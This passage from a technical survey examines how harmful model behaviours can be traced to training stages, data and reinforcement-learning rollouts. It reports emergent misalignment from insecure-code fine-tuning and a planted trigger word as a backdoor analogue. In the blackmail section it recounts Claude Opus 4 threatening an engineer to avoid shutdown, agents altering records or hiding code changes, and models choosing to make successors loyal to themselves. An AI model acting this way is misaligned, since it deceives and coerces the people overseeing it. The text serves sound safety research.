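The researchers tried this on a small model learning to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, no group contained more than 51% of cases that required carrying a digit. With POLCA, the best group contained 97%. A model trained on Wikipedia showed similar groups for grammatical constructions.

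These results support the idea that skills can develop at different times even when the overall curve is smooth, but they are weaker evidence that each skill appears suddenly. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough by finding the point where a curve's slope changes the most, and every curve has such a point, even one that bends very gently. If there are hundreds of overlapping transitions, they also don't divide a training run into a few natural stages. An investigator would have to choose which behaviour to explain before knowing which transition mattered.

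The opposite mistake is to take a jump created by the measurement for a jump in ability. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the model's accuracy on each token rises steadily from 50% to 70% and then 90%. If errors are independent, the chance of a perfect answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% and then 35%. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many reported jumps in ability have this explanation. But the paper itself reports simultaneous jumps in several continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that the tipping point on two multiple-choice tests remained under continuous measures.

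Much of this dispute concerns differences between models rather than changes during one run. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes sharp transitions in validation loss as researchers varied model size or the mixture of data. But *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) found that performance on a task could improve gradually within a run even when it jumped between model sizes. A jump between a small model and a large one therefore can't be used to date an event in the large model's training.

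The objection has less force against Lee and colleagues, because they measured continuous losses. However, the results also depend on which part of the model researchers examine. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) used a related measure on a network that was learning how particles collide. The measure changed sign as the skill developed when it covered only the attention heads (the parts that combine information from different positions in the input), but it stayed flat for the whole network.

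### Transitions during emergent misalignment

For harmful behaviour, the best evidence of stages comes from emergent misalignment. Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change during fine-tuning into several behavioural components. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that they found that changes in style and persona peaked first, while the deterioration in alignment came last and made up only about 3% of the total change in behaviour.

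Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code, and separately on secure code for comparison. In one run of DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference in misalignment between the two versions stayed near zero until step 8 of 40 and then rose sharply. By step 8, the model had already learned 93% of the insecure coding task. Only two of the 12 models became misaligned with both random seeds. For Qwen3-235B, the last checkpoint with no statistically significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. Because this measure depends on statistical significance, misalignment that grew gradually could also appear to begin only when it became large enough to detect.

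By contrast, all 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, on average after learning only 39% of the task. No checkpoint that had learned at least 90% of the task was still aligned. Such advice is close to the harmful answers in the test, so learning the task and becoming misaligned may be largely the same process.

Even in the DeepSeek run, the examples used just after step 8 aren't necessarily more responsible for the harm than the earlier ones. If the order was random, both groups contained the same kind of insecure code. Swapping them would probably leave the curve much the same, because the model would still have trained on about the same amount of bad code by each step. Stopping at step 8 prevents the harm, which shows that further training was necessary, but the first eight steps may still have contributed. The model may have learned something from the earlier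 examples that later ones extended to other subjects.

It is also unclear whether a rapid change in behaviour reflects a rapid change inside the model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that internal representations drifted back and forth during fine-tuning, regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The model's behaviour was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties of the training data, which suggests that a transition seen with one dataset may not appear with another.

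### Which behaviours have attributable transitions

A transition can be a well-defined effect even if no well-defined set of documents caused it. Induction heads are the strongest case for treating a window of training as a causal unit. They are a specific mechanism that researchers can measure directly, and giving the same type of data more weight at different times changed when or whether they formed. The causal unit is then repetitive text during a particular window, and the individual texts are largely interchangeable. A harmful behaviour that depended on one newly formed mechanism could have the same kind of cause.

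Misalignment from insecure code might be such a behaviour in some models, but misalignment from medical advice seems a weaker candidate because it develops alongside the task. OLMo 3's broad assistant habits are even weaker candidates because the model had most of them before fine-tuning. When behaviours develop at different times, there is no single correct way to divide the training run, which is also what Kaiser and Krickel's approach would suggest.

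A developer could test a suspected transition by training several models from the same seed, each with the same type and amount of harmful data removed from a window before, inside or after the transition. If removing data from the window inside the transition had the largest effect on the finished model, and other seeds gave the same result, the developer would have good reason to treat that window as a separate cause. None of these studies ran this test on a harmful behaviour.

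## Dividing responsibility between pretraining and fine-tuning

A developer divides training into stages whether or not anything changes quickly inside the model at the boundaries. Different teams or companies often run different stages, so people want to know which stage is responsible for a harmful output. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, propose a score for this. Their causal unit is a stage, defined as a set *S* of update steps, and the counterfactual is a run that skips those steps and carries out all the others. If γ measures the behaviour (for example, the log-probability of an answer), the effect of the stage is

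$$\gamma(\theta_K) - \gamma(\theta_K^{-S})$$

where $\theta_K$ are the final parameters of the real run and $\theta_K^{-S}$ those of the run without the stage.

### Scoring a stage without retraining

The method extends unrolled differentiation to an optimizer with momentum and weight decay. With momentum, the program keeps a velocity *v* that accumulates past gradients, so each gradient goes on moving the parameters for several steps. Weight decay pulls every parameter towards zero. If $g_k$ is the gradient at step *k*, μ the momentum factor and λ the weight decay, the update is

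$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + g_k + \lambda \theta_k, \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

Skipping step *t* leaves both θ and *v* where they were. Right after that step, the real run therefore differs from the counterfactual one by $\Delta\theta = -\eta_t v_{t+1}$ and $\Delta v = v_{t+1} - v_t$. Each later step changes these differences to approximately

$$\Delta v_{k+1} = \mu\, \Delta v_k + (H_k + \lambda)\, \Delta\theta_k, \qquad \Delta\theta_{k+1} = \Delta\theta_k - \eta_k\, \Delta v_{k+1}$$

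where $H_k$ is the Hessian for the batch.

For example, with a learning rate of 0.1, a momentum factor of 0.9, a curvature of 1 and no weight decay, a step that starts with zero velocity and a gradient of −1 raises θ by 0.1 and sets the velocity to −1. The difference in θ then grows to 0.18 after one more step and 0.234 after two, whereas without momentum it would shrink to 0.09 and 0.081. Weight decay acts like extra curvature and makes differences fade faster.

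The score for one step is the difference that remains at the end multiplied by the gradient of γ. The score for a stage is the sum of the scores for its steps. As with Data Value Embedding, a developer can calculate the remaining differences once and reuse them for any output.

### Blond hair and toxic comments

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could use the scores to find the part of training in which a model learns a misleading shortcut. They trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where hair colour is correlated with gender. They divided the run into ten stages and scored each by how much it raised the log-likelihood of the person's gender, with gender as the label. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages lowered this log-likelihood by 0.113, and retraining without the lowest-scoring stage raised it by 0.0856. They found similar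 results for a language model trained to detect toxic comments, where the shortcut was based on religious terms.

Another test used three stages, each with its own data, and compared the estimated effect of each stage with the result of retraining without it. The correlations across test examples were 0.55, 0.70 and 0.84 for the photographs and between 0.86 and 0.98 for the comments. An adapted version of Data Value Embedding had lower correlations in all six cases, including 0.42 for the last stage of the photographs.

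These stages were tiny. The ten-stage run on toxic comments used 5,000 comments in batches of 50, so a stage averaged ten steps. Both models had already been pretrained elsewhere, and the researchers didn't score pretraining as a stage. They describe the method's use on large models as an open question. The method also had more trouble identifying planted bad data when the examples were spread evenly over all the batches, because no batch stood out.

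### When the sum is too small

The three-step run worked by hand shows that the sum of the steps' estimated effects can differ from the true effect of the whole stage. If the stage consists of steps 2 and 3, the method gives 0.125 for each and 0.25 for the stage, but the true effect of skipping both is 0.375.

Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error of their estimate, which is zero if the Hessian doesn't change as the parameters move. The Hessian in the three-step run is constant, yet the estimate is off by 0.125, so the bound can't be right as stated. It does hold for skipping a single step. Extending it to a whole stage assumes that the updates skipped in the counterfactual run equal those made in the real run. But the update at step 3 would have been larger without step 2, and the difference is exactly 0.125.

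A simple repair for a block of consecutive steps is to take the whole change over the block, here 0.375, and follow it through the later steps only. This gives the right answer for every such block in the three-step run. In a large model, the approximation would still get worse as the change became bigger, and pretraining makes the biggest change.

The high correlations with retraining don't rule out this error, because correlation ignores scale. If every estimate for a stage were two-thirds of the true value, the correlation would still be 1. But the error matters when comparing stages, because the method gives steps 1 and 2 together only twice the score of step 3, although they have three times the effect.

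### When the sum is too large

The separate effects of the stages can also add up to more than their combined effect, if one stage's data does harm only because of what an earlier stage taught. Suppose *a* is how well a model can imitate a villain, *b* is how strongly it associates the villain with its own role as an assistant, and its tendency to give harmful answers is the product *ab*. Pretraining raises *a* from 0 to 1, and fine-tuning raises *b* from 0 to 1. Skipping either stage lowers the tendency from 1 to 0, so each stage has an effect of 1. These effects add up to 2, but the two stages together raise the tendency by only 1.

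A developer might instead measure the model after each stage and credit that stage with the change since the previous measurement. These credits always add up to the total change. In this example, however, fine-tuning gets all the credit because the harmful answers appear only after it, although they depend just as much on pretraining. The Shapley value would give each stage half the credit.

Skipping all of pretraining isn't a very informative test. A model fine-tuned from random parameters on a few thousand pieces of bad advice would not write coherent answers, so every output, good or bad, depends on pretraining in this sense. To find out what pretraining contributed to a particular harm, one has to change part of the pretraining data and keep the rest.

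### Where the harmful personas come from

If the persona explanation is right, fine-tuning on bad advice only strengthens characters that the model learned in pretraining, so emergent misalignment may be a real case where both stages are necessary. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) looked for the kind of text these characters come from.

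Researchers fine-tuned four open models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained comparison models on good advice in the same fields. The models trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time. Using sparse autoencoders, the researchers found the features whose average activation on 44 test prompts differed most between the two versions of each model. They then chose about 30 candidates per model from the features' descriptions, including features for sarcasm, manipulation and attempts to bypass a model's restrictions.

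To test whether a feature affects behaviour, they added its direction to the activations of a model trained on good advice. About a fifth of the candidates produced misaligned answers. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3 27B, produced them 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice. Random features from the same pool had almost no effect. In the best cases, subtracting some of the harmful features from misaligned models, or strengthening safety-related features, reduced misaligned answers to 1–3%. OpenAI got below 1% by strengthening a single "assistant persona" feature. These results are causal evidence only that the features affect the answers.

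The evidence linking pretraining documents to the features is correlational. Vetter and colleagues ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that had produced misaligned answers. The top documents included descriptions of villains from fan sites, accounts of domination and abuse, and mocking opinion pieces. Because the models' pretraining data is secret, the documents came from an open collection, and some may never have been in the training data. A feature can activate strongly on text the model was never trained on, so a high activation doesn't show that the text helped to form the feature. The researchers acknowledge this, and say that adding or removing such documents during pretraining would have been too expensive.

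Fine-tuning models on a feature's top 1,000 documents increased the feature's activation in 21 of 23 cases. It did not reliably produce misalignment, even after another language model had tidied the text and matched each document with a user request. The effect was clearer after training on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote using the documents as inspiration. The table gives the percentage of misaligned answers after training on 1,000 examples at the same learning rate.

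| Training data | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected documents, tidied | 2.29% | 4.58% |
| New answers inspired by selected documents | 6.25% | 10.42% |
| New answers inspired by random documents | 3.75% | 3.96% |

The tidied documents also made 73% of Gemma 2's answers incoherent, and 32% of Gemma 3's. The subject matter had some effect, since selected documents inspired more harmful data than random ones. But the form or wording of the answers mattered too, and the experiment can't separate the two because a language model wrote all the new answers.

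The failure of the human-written text is weak evidence about its role in pretraining, because the models already had the features when the researchers used it. These documents may have helped create *a* even if they are ineffective at raising *b*. Vetter and colleagues similarly suggest that fine-tuning connects an existing persona to the role of assistant.

The effect of fine-tuning on a persona depends on the training method as well as the data. In experiments with Qwen2.5, *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) found that LoRA training on insecure code moved the model towards a misaligned persona, while training all the parameters on either secure or insecure code moved it slightly away.

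### Changing what pretraining says about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, which differed mainly in what their training text said about AI. The first used ordinary web text. The second used web text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, including fictional machines like HAL, with other documents repeated to fill the gap. The other two used the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly for one model and well for the other.

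The researchers then gave each model situations in which an AI assistant must choose between two actions, such as making its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to the assistant's own. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the article-based questions, but did not specifically cover those in the textbook-based questions. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training (supervised fine-tuning and preference training).

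| Pretraining text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The shutdown case lacked this kind of test. The result supports the idea that text about AI affects how a model expects an AI to behave. But the filter also removed neutral discussion, so the drop from 45% to 31% can't be attributed solely to removing stories about dangerous machines. Adding more bad examples had little effect, perhaps because ordinary text already contained enough of them. Each model also came from a single run that took about 20,000 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and the researchers couldn't measure how much the results would vary with another seed, which matters most for the six-point rise.

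All four models then received the same post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining also included examples of well-behaved AI. The model pretrained on additional examples of bad behaviour ended up less misaligned than the one pretrained on ordinary text, although it had been slightly more misaligned before post-training. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behaviour in pretraining may make it easier for post-training to target. If so, whether the same documents are harmful or helpful depends on the post-training that follows.

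The effect of post-training also depended on the pretraining data. Post-training lowered misalignment in the model pretrained on ordinary text, but slightly raised it in the model whose pretraining data had text about well-behaved AI added. The question of how much post-training contributed to misalignment therefore has no single answer, even for one post-training recipe and one test.

Timing within pretraining also mattered. Before post-training, the synthetic documents had a larger effect on models when they were added only at the end of pretraining than when they were spread throughout. After post-training, models that had seen text about well-behaved AI throughout pretraining chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for models that saw about a tenth as much of it, all in the last 1% of the run. Text about badly behaved AI could leave a model more misaligned even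 after post-training if it was added late, but not if it was spread throughout. A single score for all of pretraining would not show these differences.

Tice and colleagues also tried to use the well-behaved examples to prevent emergent misalignment, but this didn't work. The failure is some evidence that the personas behind the misalignment don't come mainly from text about AI, which would fit the human villains among Vetter and colleagues' documents. The evidence is weak because adding good characters doesn't remove the bad ones. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) goes further by building an assistant with particular values into pretraining, and reports that this made models better aligned and more robust.

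### Tracing blackmail to a stage

Anthropic has reported that, in a fictional test, Claude Opus 4 often threatened to reveal something damaging about an engineer after learning that he was about to shut it down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to this behaviour, one of several problems Anthropic found when it assessed the Claude 4 models during training.

According to a summary by the blog ice-ice-bear (2026), Anthropic considered two explanations for Claude's blackmail behaviour. Badly designed rewards in post-training might have encouraged it by accident, or it might have come from pretraining and survived because post-training didn't suppress it. Anthropic settled on the second. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) reports that the company traced the behaviour to science fiction in the training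 data.

According to the same summary, the blackmail rate was 96% for Opus 4 and 0% for every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, and teaching a model why an action is right worked much better than showing it the right action. The improvement is strong evidence that later training can remove the behaviour in this test, but much weaker evidence about where the behaviour came from, since post-training could remove a habit whichever stage had created it. Switching preference labels in OLMo 2 raised the same difficulty. Anthropic has described other failures in simulated deployments, such as an agent altering records or hiding a code change, so a score of zero on one test doesn't mean that a model is safe in general.

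Checkpoints would provide better evidence. If rewards created the blackmail, it should be rare before reinforcement learning and become more common during it. If it came from pretraining, an early checkpoint should already show it, provided that the checkpoint could follow the scenario at all, which was a problem with OLMo 3. Attributing the blackmail to the stories in particular would require something like Tice and colleagues' filtered run.

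The second explanation involves both pretraining and post-training, because it includes post-training's failure to prevent blackmail. Comparing the model with one that skipped post-training can't measure this failure. If post-training reduced blackmail slightly, that comparison would give it a negative score for blackmail, even though better post-training would have prevented the behaviour. Measuring the failure requires comparing the actual post-training with post-training the company could have carried out instead.

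### Causing harm and being to blame

The measure that Zhang and colleagues call an accountability score estimates a causal effect. Blame, by contrast, belongs to people and organisations and depends partly on what they could have foreseen. Chockler and Halpern define blame as expected degree of responsibility, which makes the difference between causal effect and blame easy to calculate.

Suppose one company pretrains a model that can imitate villains, another fine-tunes it on bad advice, and the harm would not have occurred without both steps. Each company has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the first could reasonably expect one customer in 50 to use such data, its blame is 0.02. If the second knew of experiments in which nine out of ten models became broadly harmful after similar fine-tuning, its blame is 0.9. Before anyone had discovered emergent misalignment, the second company might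 reasonably have put the chance of harm at one in 100, and its blame would then be 0.01. The training runs, the final model and the attribution scores would be the same whether or not the second company knew of the risk.

A company can also be to blame for a training stage that reduced the harm. Tice and colleagues added stories of treacherous AI to the pretraining data and, after post-training, ended up with a better-behaved model. Someone who added such stories to corrupt a model might get the same result. The stories would then have a negative score for misalignment, but the person who added them would have had every reason to expect them to make the model worse.

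When one company runs every training stage, as Anthropic does with Claude, dividing the effect between stages can help the company decide which stage to change, but it doesn't divide the blame between companies. The stage to change may not be the one where the behaviour began. Anthropic believes that Claude's blackmail behaviour came from pretraining, but removed it with later training.

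## Reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training data

In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the documents exist before training starts, so removing one leaves the others unchanged. In reinforcement learning, removing a rollout changes the next update, and the altered model then writes different rollouts for the rest of the run. To say what would have happened without a rollout, an investigator must decide how to treat the later ones.

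### Two ways to remove a rollout

Rege defines two counterfactuals. Replay skips the update from a rollout and then trains on the recorded later rollouts, even if the altered model would not have written them. Conditional intervention keeps the history up to and including the rollout, skips its update, and lets the altered model generate new data from then on. The two agree when the dataset is fixed, because the later data don't depend on the model.

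They can disagree even about whether a rollout helped or hurt, as an example adapted from one of Rege's proofs shows. Suppose that, when asked a question, a model gives dangerous advice with probability *p* and safe advice otherwise. A careless grader gives every answer a reward of 1. Each update raises the log-odds of the answer the model just gave by the learning rate divided by that answer's probability, so the log-odds of an unlikely answer increases more.

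In round 1, *p* is 0.25 and the model gives the dangerous advice. With a learning rate of about 0.275, the log-odds rise by 1.1, so *p* becomes 0.5. In round 2, the learning rate is 1.5 and the model answers again. The table gives the final value of *p*.

| Answer in round 2 | With the round 1 update | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 0.953 | 0.993 |
| Safe | 0.047 | 0.043 |

In the original run, the two answers in round 2 are equally likely, so *p* ends at 0.500 on average. Replay removes the round 1 update but keeps those chances, and the average becomes 0.518, which suggests that the first rollout made the model slightly safer. But without that update, the model would have given the dangerous advice in round 2 only a quarter of the time. Conditional intervention uses this lower probability and gives 0.25 × 0.993 + 0.75 × 0.043 = 0.281, so by this measure the first rollout made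 the model much more dangerous.

To see where the difference comes from, let *c* be a possible sequence of later rollouts. Let *P*(*c*) be its probability and *F*(*c*) the final behaviour it leads to, and let *P*′ and *F*′ be the same quantities without the update. The full effect of the rollout is

$$\sum_c P(c)\,\bigl[F(c) - F'(c)\bigr] + \sum_c \bigl[P(c) - P'(c)\bigr]\,F'(c)$$

where the first sum is the average replay effect and the second comes from the change in later data. In the example, these are −0.018 and 0.237, which add up to 0.219. Rege proves the corresponding formula for small changes in a rollout's weight.

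Replay gives the wrong sign because skipping round 1 makes the dangerous answer less likely, so the same recorded answer gets a push of 6 instead of 3 in round 2. Rege attributes such reversals to self-correction, in which getting no reward for a bad choice leads the learner to choose better next time. That can't explain this reversal, because a reward of zero changes nothing under the update rule in the proof.

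The example also requires a high learning rate. Rege shows that the gap between the two counterfactuals shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the probabilities of the possible actions stay away from 0 and 1. Developers do use small learning rates, but the condition on probabilities is doubtful for language models, which give most possible responses a probability close to zero.

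### When logged data are enough

One can calculate a replay effect from the logs of a run, but the logs don't generally determine the effect of an intervention. Rege proves this with environments that look identical in every log. Suppose that a learner's state θ is 0 after round 1, or −1 if one skips the update, and that the environment then produces a certain outcome with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\theta}} .$$

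In the real run θ is 0, so this probability is 50% whatever γ is. Without the update, it would still be 50% if γ were 0, but 12% if γ were 2. Even unlimited logs from the real run would not reveal γ, and neither would replaying every possible outcome.

The logs are enough if the model affects later data only through its choice of responses and the logs cover everything the altered model might do. The investigator must also know the update rule and how likely the model was to give each response, and be able to evaluate the final behaviour from the logged data. Each recorded outcome is then weighted by its probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the original. In the first example, the dangerous answer in round 2 gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and the safe one 0.75/0.5 = 1.5. The weighted average of the final values is again 0.281.

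Training a language model on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed grader seems to meet the main condition. Training would not meet it if, for example, people wrote prompts based on unrecorded conversations with the current model.

Rege's result also requires knowing the probabilities of all possible logs, whereas a developer usually has the log of one run. The weights of successive rollouts multiply, so a few logs can dominate the average. If each of 1,000 later rollouts in a log were 1% more likely without the update, the log would have a weight of about 21,000.

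### Looking only a short way ahead

*A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids the problem by looking within a single round of training. In each round, the model fills a buffer with new data and trains on it before collecting more, so the data are fixed during the round. The method gives each record in the buffer a TracIn score for its effect on a target such as the expected reward.

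When Hu and colleagues removed the records with negative scores and repeated the round, performance consistently improved. They also filtered every round while training GPT-Neo 2.7B, a language model, to write less toxic text. The filtering discarded about half of the data and cut the total running time to roughly a quarter. The method is useful for improving training, but they acknowledge that its scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. It also can't trace a harmful behavior to a rollout from many rounds earlier.

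In *RL-IF*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026) follow a single occurrence across rounds. They divide its influence into an optimization effect, which passes through later updates, and a sampling effect, through the choice of later data. They tested their estimates on two simulated robots over two rounds, generating new round 2 data with each retrained model. For one robot, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.191 with the optimization effect alone and 0.192 with both effects. For the other, it was 0.218 either way.

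These results suggest that the sampling effect may often be small enough to ignore, but the evidence is limited. With two rounds, the data could change only once. With correlations of about 0.2, both estimates also miss most of what happened in retraining, and some of what they miss could be the sampling effect. Liu and colleagues say that the effect need not always be small.

### A planted trigger with a known source

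Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested whether attribution methods can find the rollouts behind a behaviour when the experimenter already knows which rollouts those are. The test, BehaviorTrace, trains Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, to write the nonsense word "QZXBT" when a prompt contains another nonsense word, "frobnitz". The behaviour is harmless, but a trigger for dangerous advice could work in the same way.

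Training began with 200 supervised warm-up steps on ten examples of the behaviour, followed by 1,000 steps of group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning for language models. During the first 200 GRPO steps, the program selected about half of the rollouts at random and gave them a bonus reward of 8 if they contained "QZXBT". An attribution method should find these boosted rollouts. By the end of training, the model produced "QZXBT" for 100%, 40% and 70% of 20 test prompts across three random seeds.

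In GRPO, the model writes a group of responses to each prompt, four in this case, and the program compares their rewards. If $r_i$ is the reward of response *i*, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. For example, rewards of 8, 0, 0 and 0 give advantages of about 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58. If all four rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

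So removing one rollout can mean two different things. Suppose we remove the response with the reward of 8. If we recalculate the advantages, the other three rewards are equal, so the group stops affecting the model. If we keep the original advantages, the other three responses still become less likely. Removing the whole group avoids this ambiguity, which is one reason to treat the group as the causal unit.

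Nautiyal confirmed that the boosted rollouts mattered by retraining without them. This test used an earlier, otherwise similar version of the experiment in which the bonus applied throughout training. Removing the boosted rollouts lowered the share of test prompts that produced the word by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 with the three seeds. Removing the same number of random other rollouts made no difference with any seed.

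This is good evidence that the boosted rollouts as a group strengthened the behaviour, but the measurements are coarse. With 20 prompts, a drop of 0.15 is only three prompts, and a small effect from the random removal might not show up. Nautiyal doesn't specify whether retraining reused the later rollouts or generated new ones, so it's unclear which of Rege's counterfactuals the figures describe.

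### Gradient size and shared scores

The attribution methods compared the gradients from training with the gradient for producing "QZXBT". Each method selected as many rollouts as there were boosted ones, and Nautiyal measured what fraction of the selection was boosted. As a control, one ranking ignored the behaviour and used only the size of each gradient.

| | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
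| Best method that used the behaviour | 0.404 | 0.392 | 0.421 |
| Gradient size alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| Random guessing | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |

The methods did more than four times as well as guessing, but the control, which used gradient size alone, beat them with two of the three seeds. Gradient size did well because GRPO learns only from groups with unequal rewards, and the bonus makes rewards unequal. Large gradients therefore tend to come from steps with boosted rollouts, whatever those rollouts contain.

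All the methods were finding the steps in which the model had learned something. They could not find individual rollouts, because the program stored one gradient per step and gave every rollout in that step the same score. If 7 of a step's 16 rollouts were boosted, a method that correctly chose the step would also choose the 9 that were not. Among the early steps with nonzero gradients, guessing scored 0.43 to 0.47, and no method differed from guessing by more than about 0.03. Even a perfect ranking of the steps would have reached only 0.55 to 0.58.

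The local method of Hu and colleagues scored zero over the whole run because it used only recent rollouts, and the bonus had ended long before. The method's task is to explain the latest updates, and this score doesn't show that it fails at that.

### Separate scores for each rollout

Nautiyal then calculated a separate gradient for each rollout. The training logs didn't contain the original text, so the model from step 100 wrote new responses. The methods had to rank responses containing "QZXBT" above others in the same group. Since the model had never trained on these responses, the test measures whether a method recognises the behaviour rather than whether it finds the cause. As with harmful fine-tuning data, a method could be good at recognising the behaviour but bad at finding its cause.

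A response's fluency, measured by the average log-probability of its tokens, predicted whether it contained the word at least as well as any gradient method. With seed 2, fluency ranked a response with the word above one without it 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used the behaviour. By step 100, 82% to 93% of responses contained the word, so responses without it were unusual and had a lower probability. An investigator could easily mistake a method that detects typical responses for one that detects the behaviour.

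After Nautiyal controlled for fluency, the results depended on the random seed. With seed 0, only the size of the gradient distinguished the responses. With seed 1, only its direction did, and with seed 2, both did. On a new set of responses from the seed 1 model, direction was no longer clearly better than guessing. A study that used a single seed could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about the same method, depending on which seed it used.

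Nautiyal isolated the gradient for the tokens of "QZXBT" and compared it with a target built from the word as it appeared in real responses. The cosine similarity was positive for all three seeds (0.230, 0.114 and 0.295). It was close to zero or negative when the target instead put the word at the start of an artificial reply. The signal may disappear in the gradient of a whole response because these few tokens make up a small part of it.

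This suggests scoring short spans of text instead of whole rollouts, which Nautiyal treats as a lead for future work. Some similarity is unsurprising, though, when both gradients come from the same word in similar contexts. Span-level scores also might not help with a behaviour such as sycophancy, which has no characteristic word and can have a very diffuse source.

BehaviorTrace is the work of one independent researcher, who used one small model and one reinforcement learning algorithm. It shows that some apparently successful attributions have a simpler explanation, but it doesn't establish that attribution in reinforcement learning is impossible. The per-rollout test covered only one of the methods, at a single checkpoint.

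### The rollout, the reward rule or the warm-up

Particular rollouts, the rule that rewarded them, and the warm-up that made them possible could each count as the cause of the planted behaviour. Whether a single rollout matters depends largely on how common the behaviour is when the bonus begins. Suppose 1% of rollouts contain the word and earn the bonus, and each step has 16 rollouts. If we remove one boosted rollout and let training continue, another appears after about six steps on average, so it is a backup cause. But if only one rollout in 100,000 contains the word, the chance of another in the next 200 steps is about 3%. A single lucky rollout could then start a process that would otherwise never have begun, and we could reasonably call that rollout the cause.

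The rollouts in BehaviorTrace were probably much closer to the common case, since most responses contained the word by step 100. The reward rule is therefore the better unit for explaining why reinforcement learning strengthened the behaviour. Different seeds produced different boosted rollouts, but the behaviour emerged every time. So by Yablo's test, the rule is more proportional to the effect than any particular set of rollouts. But the rule, like the grading fault in OLMo 2's preference data, isn't an additional cause alongside the rollouts.

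OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a harmless habit its models developed of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared rollouts for the same task and found that, in 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward designed to encourage this personality was higher for rollouts that contained these words than for those that didn't. During training, mentions also increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without the personality prompt.

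Searching for the one rollout that taught the model to mention goblins would have been pointless, because the reward favoured thousands of interchangeable ones. But removing the reward after it has shaped a model's outputs isn't always enough. OpenAI found many examples with these words in the supervised fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and explains that developers reuse model-generated rollouts as such data. A reward in one model's training can thus affect a later model through ordinary documents. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so we can't tell from the repair how much each contributed. Its evidence about the reward comes from comparing scores and word counts, which is weaker than a retraining test.

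The warm-up is also a strong candidate for the cause. "QZXBT" is a nonsense word, so a model that had never encountered it would almost never write it, and the bonus would have nothing to reward. Similarly, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that a model can't learn to exploit a flaw in a reward system if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers the flaw.

How much a model learns from the same rollouts also depends on the checkpoint where training starts. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B, one from the end of pretraining and one from shortly afterwards, early in midtraining. They used the same two sets of stored rollouts and the same random rewards for both checkpoints, and trained each 16 times. With one set, arithmetic accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points for the earlier checkpoint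 and 4.5 for the later one. With the other set, it rose by 2.9 and 13.7 points. Because the rollouts and rewards were the same, the difference must come from what the model had already learned.

In BehaviorTrace, the warm-up may explain most of the behaviour in some runs. In the removal test with seed 0, the model still produced the word for about 65% of the prompts after Nautiyal removed the boosted rollouts. The reward accounts for the remaining 35 points, but it could not have had this effect without the warm-up, so the two causes interact, as pretraining and fine-tuning can.

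To separate the effects of the warm-up and the bonus, a developer could train the model with both, with each alone, and with neither. If the bonus alone never produced the word and the warm-up alone produced it 65% of the time, a developer who wanted to eliminate the behaviour should remove the warm-up examples, because removing the bonus would only weaken it. In the goblin case, OpenAI had no similar set of ten examples to remove, since a model learns the word "goblin" from ordinary text, so changing the reward was more practical.
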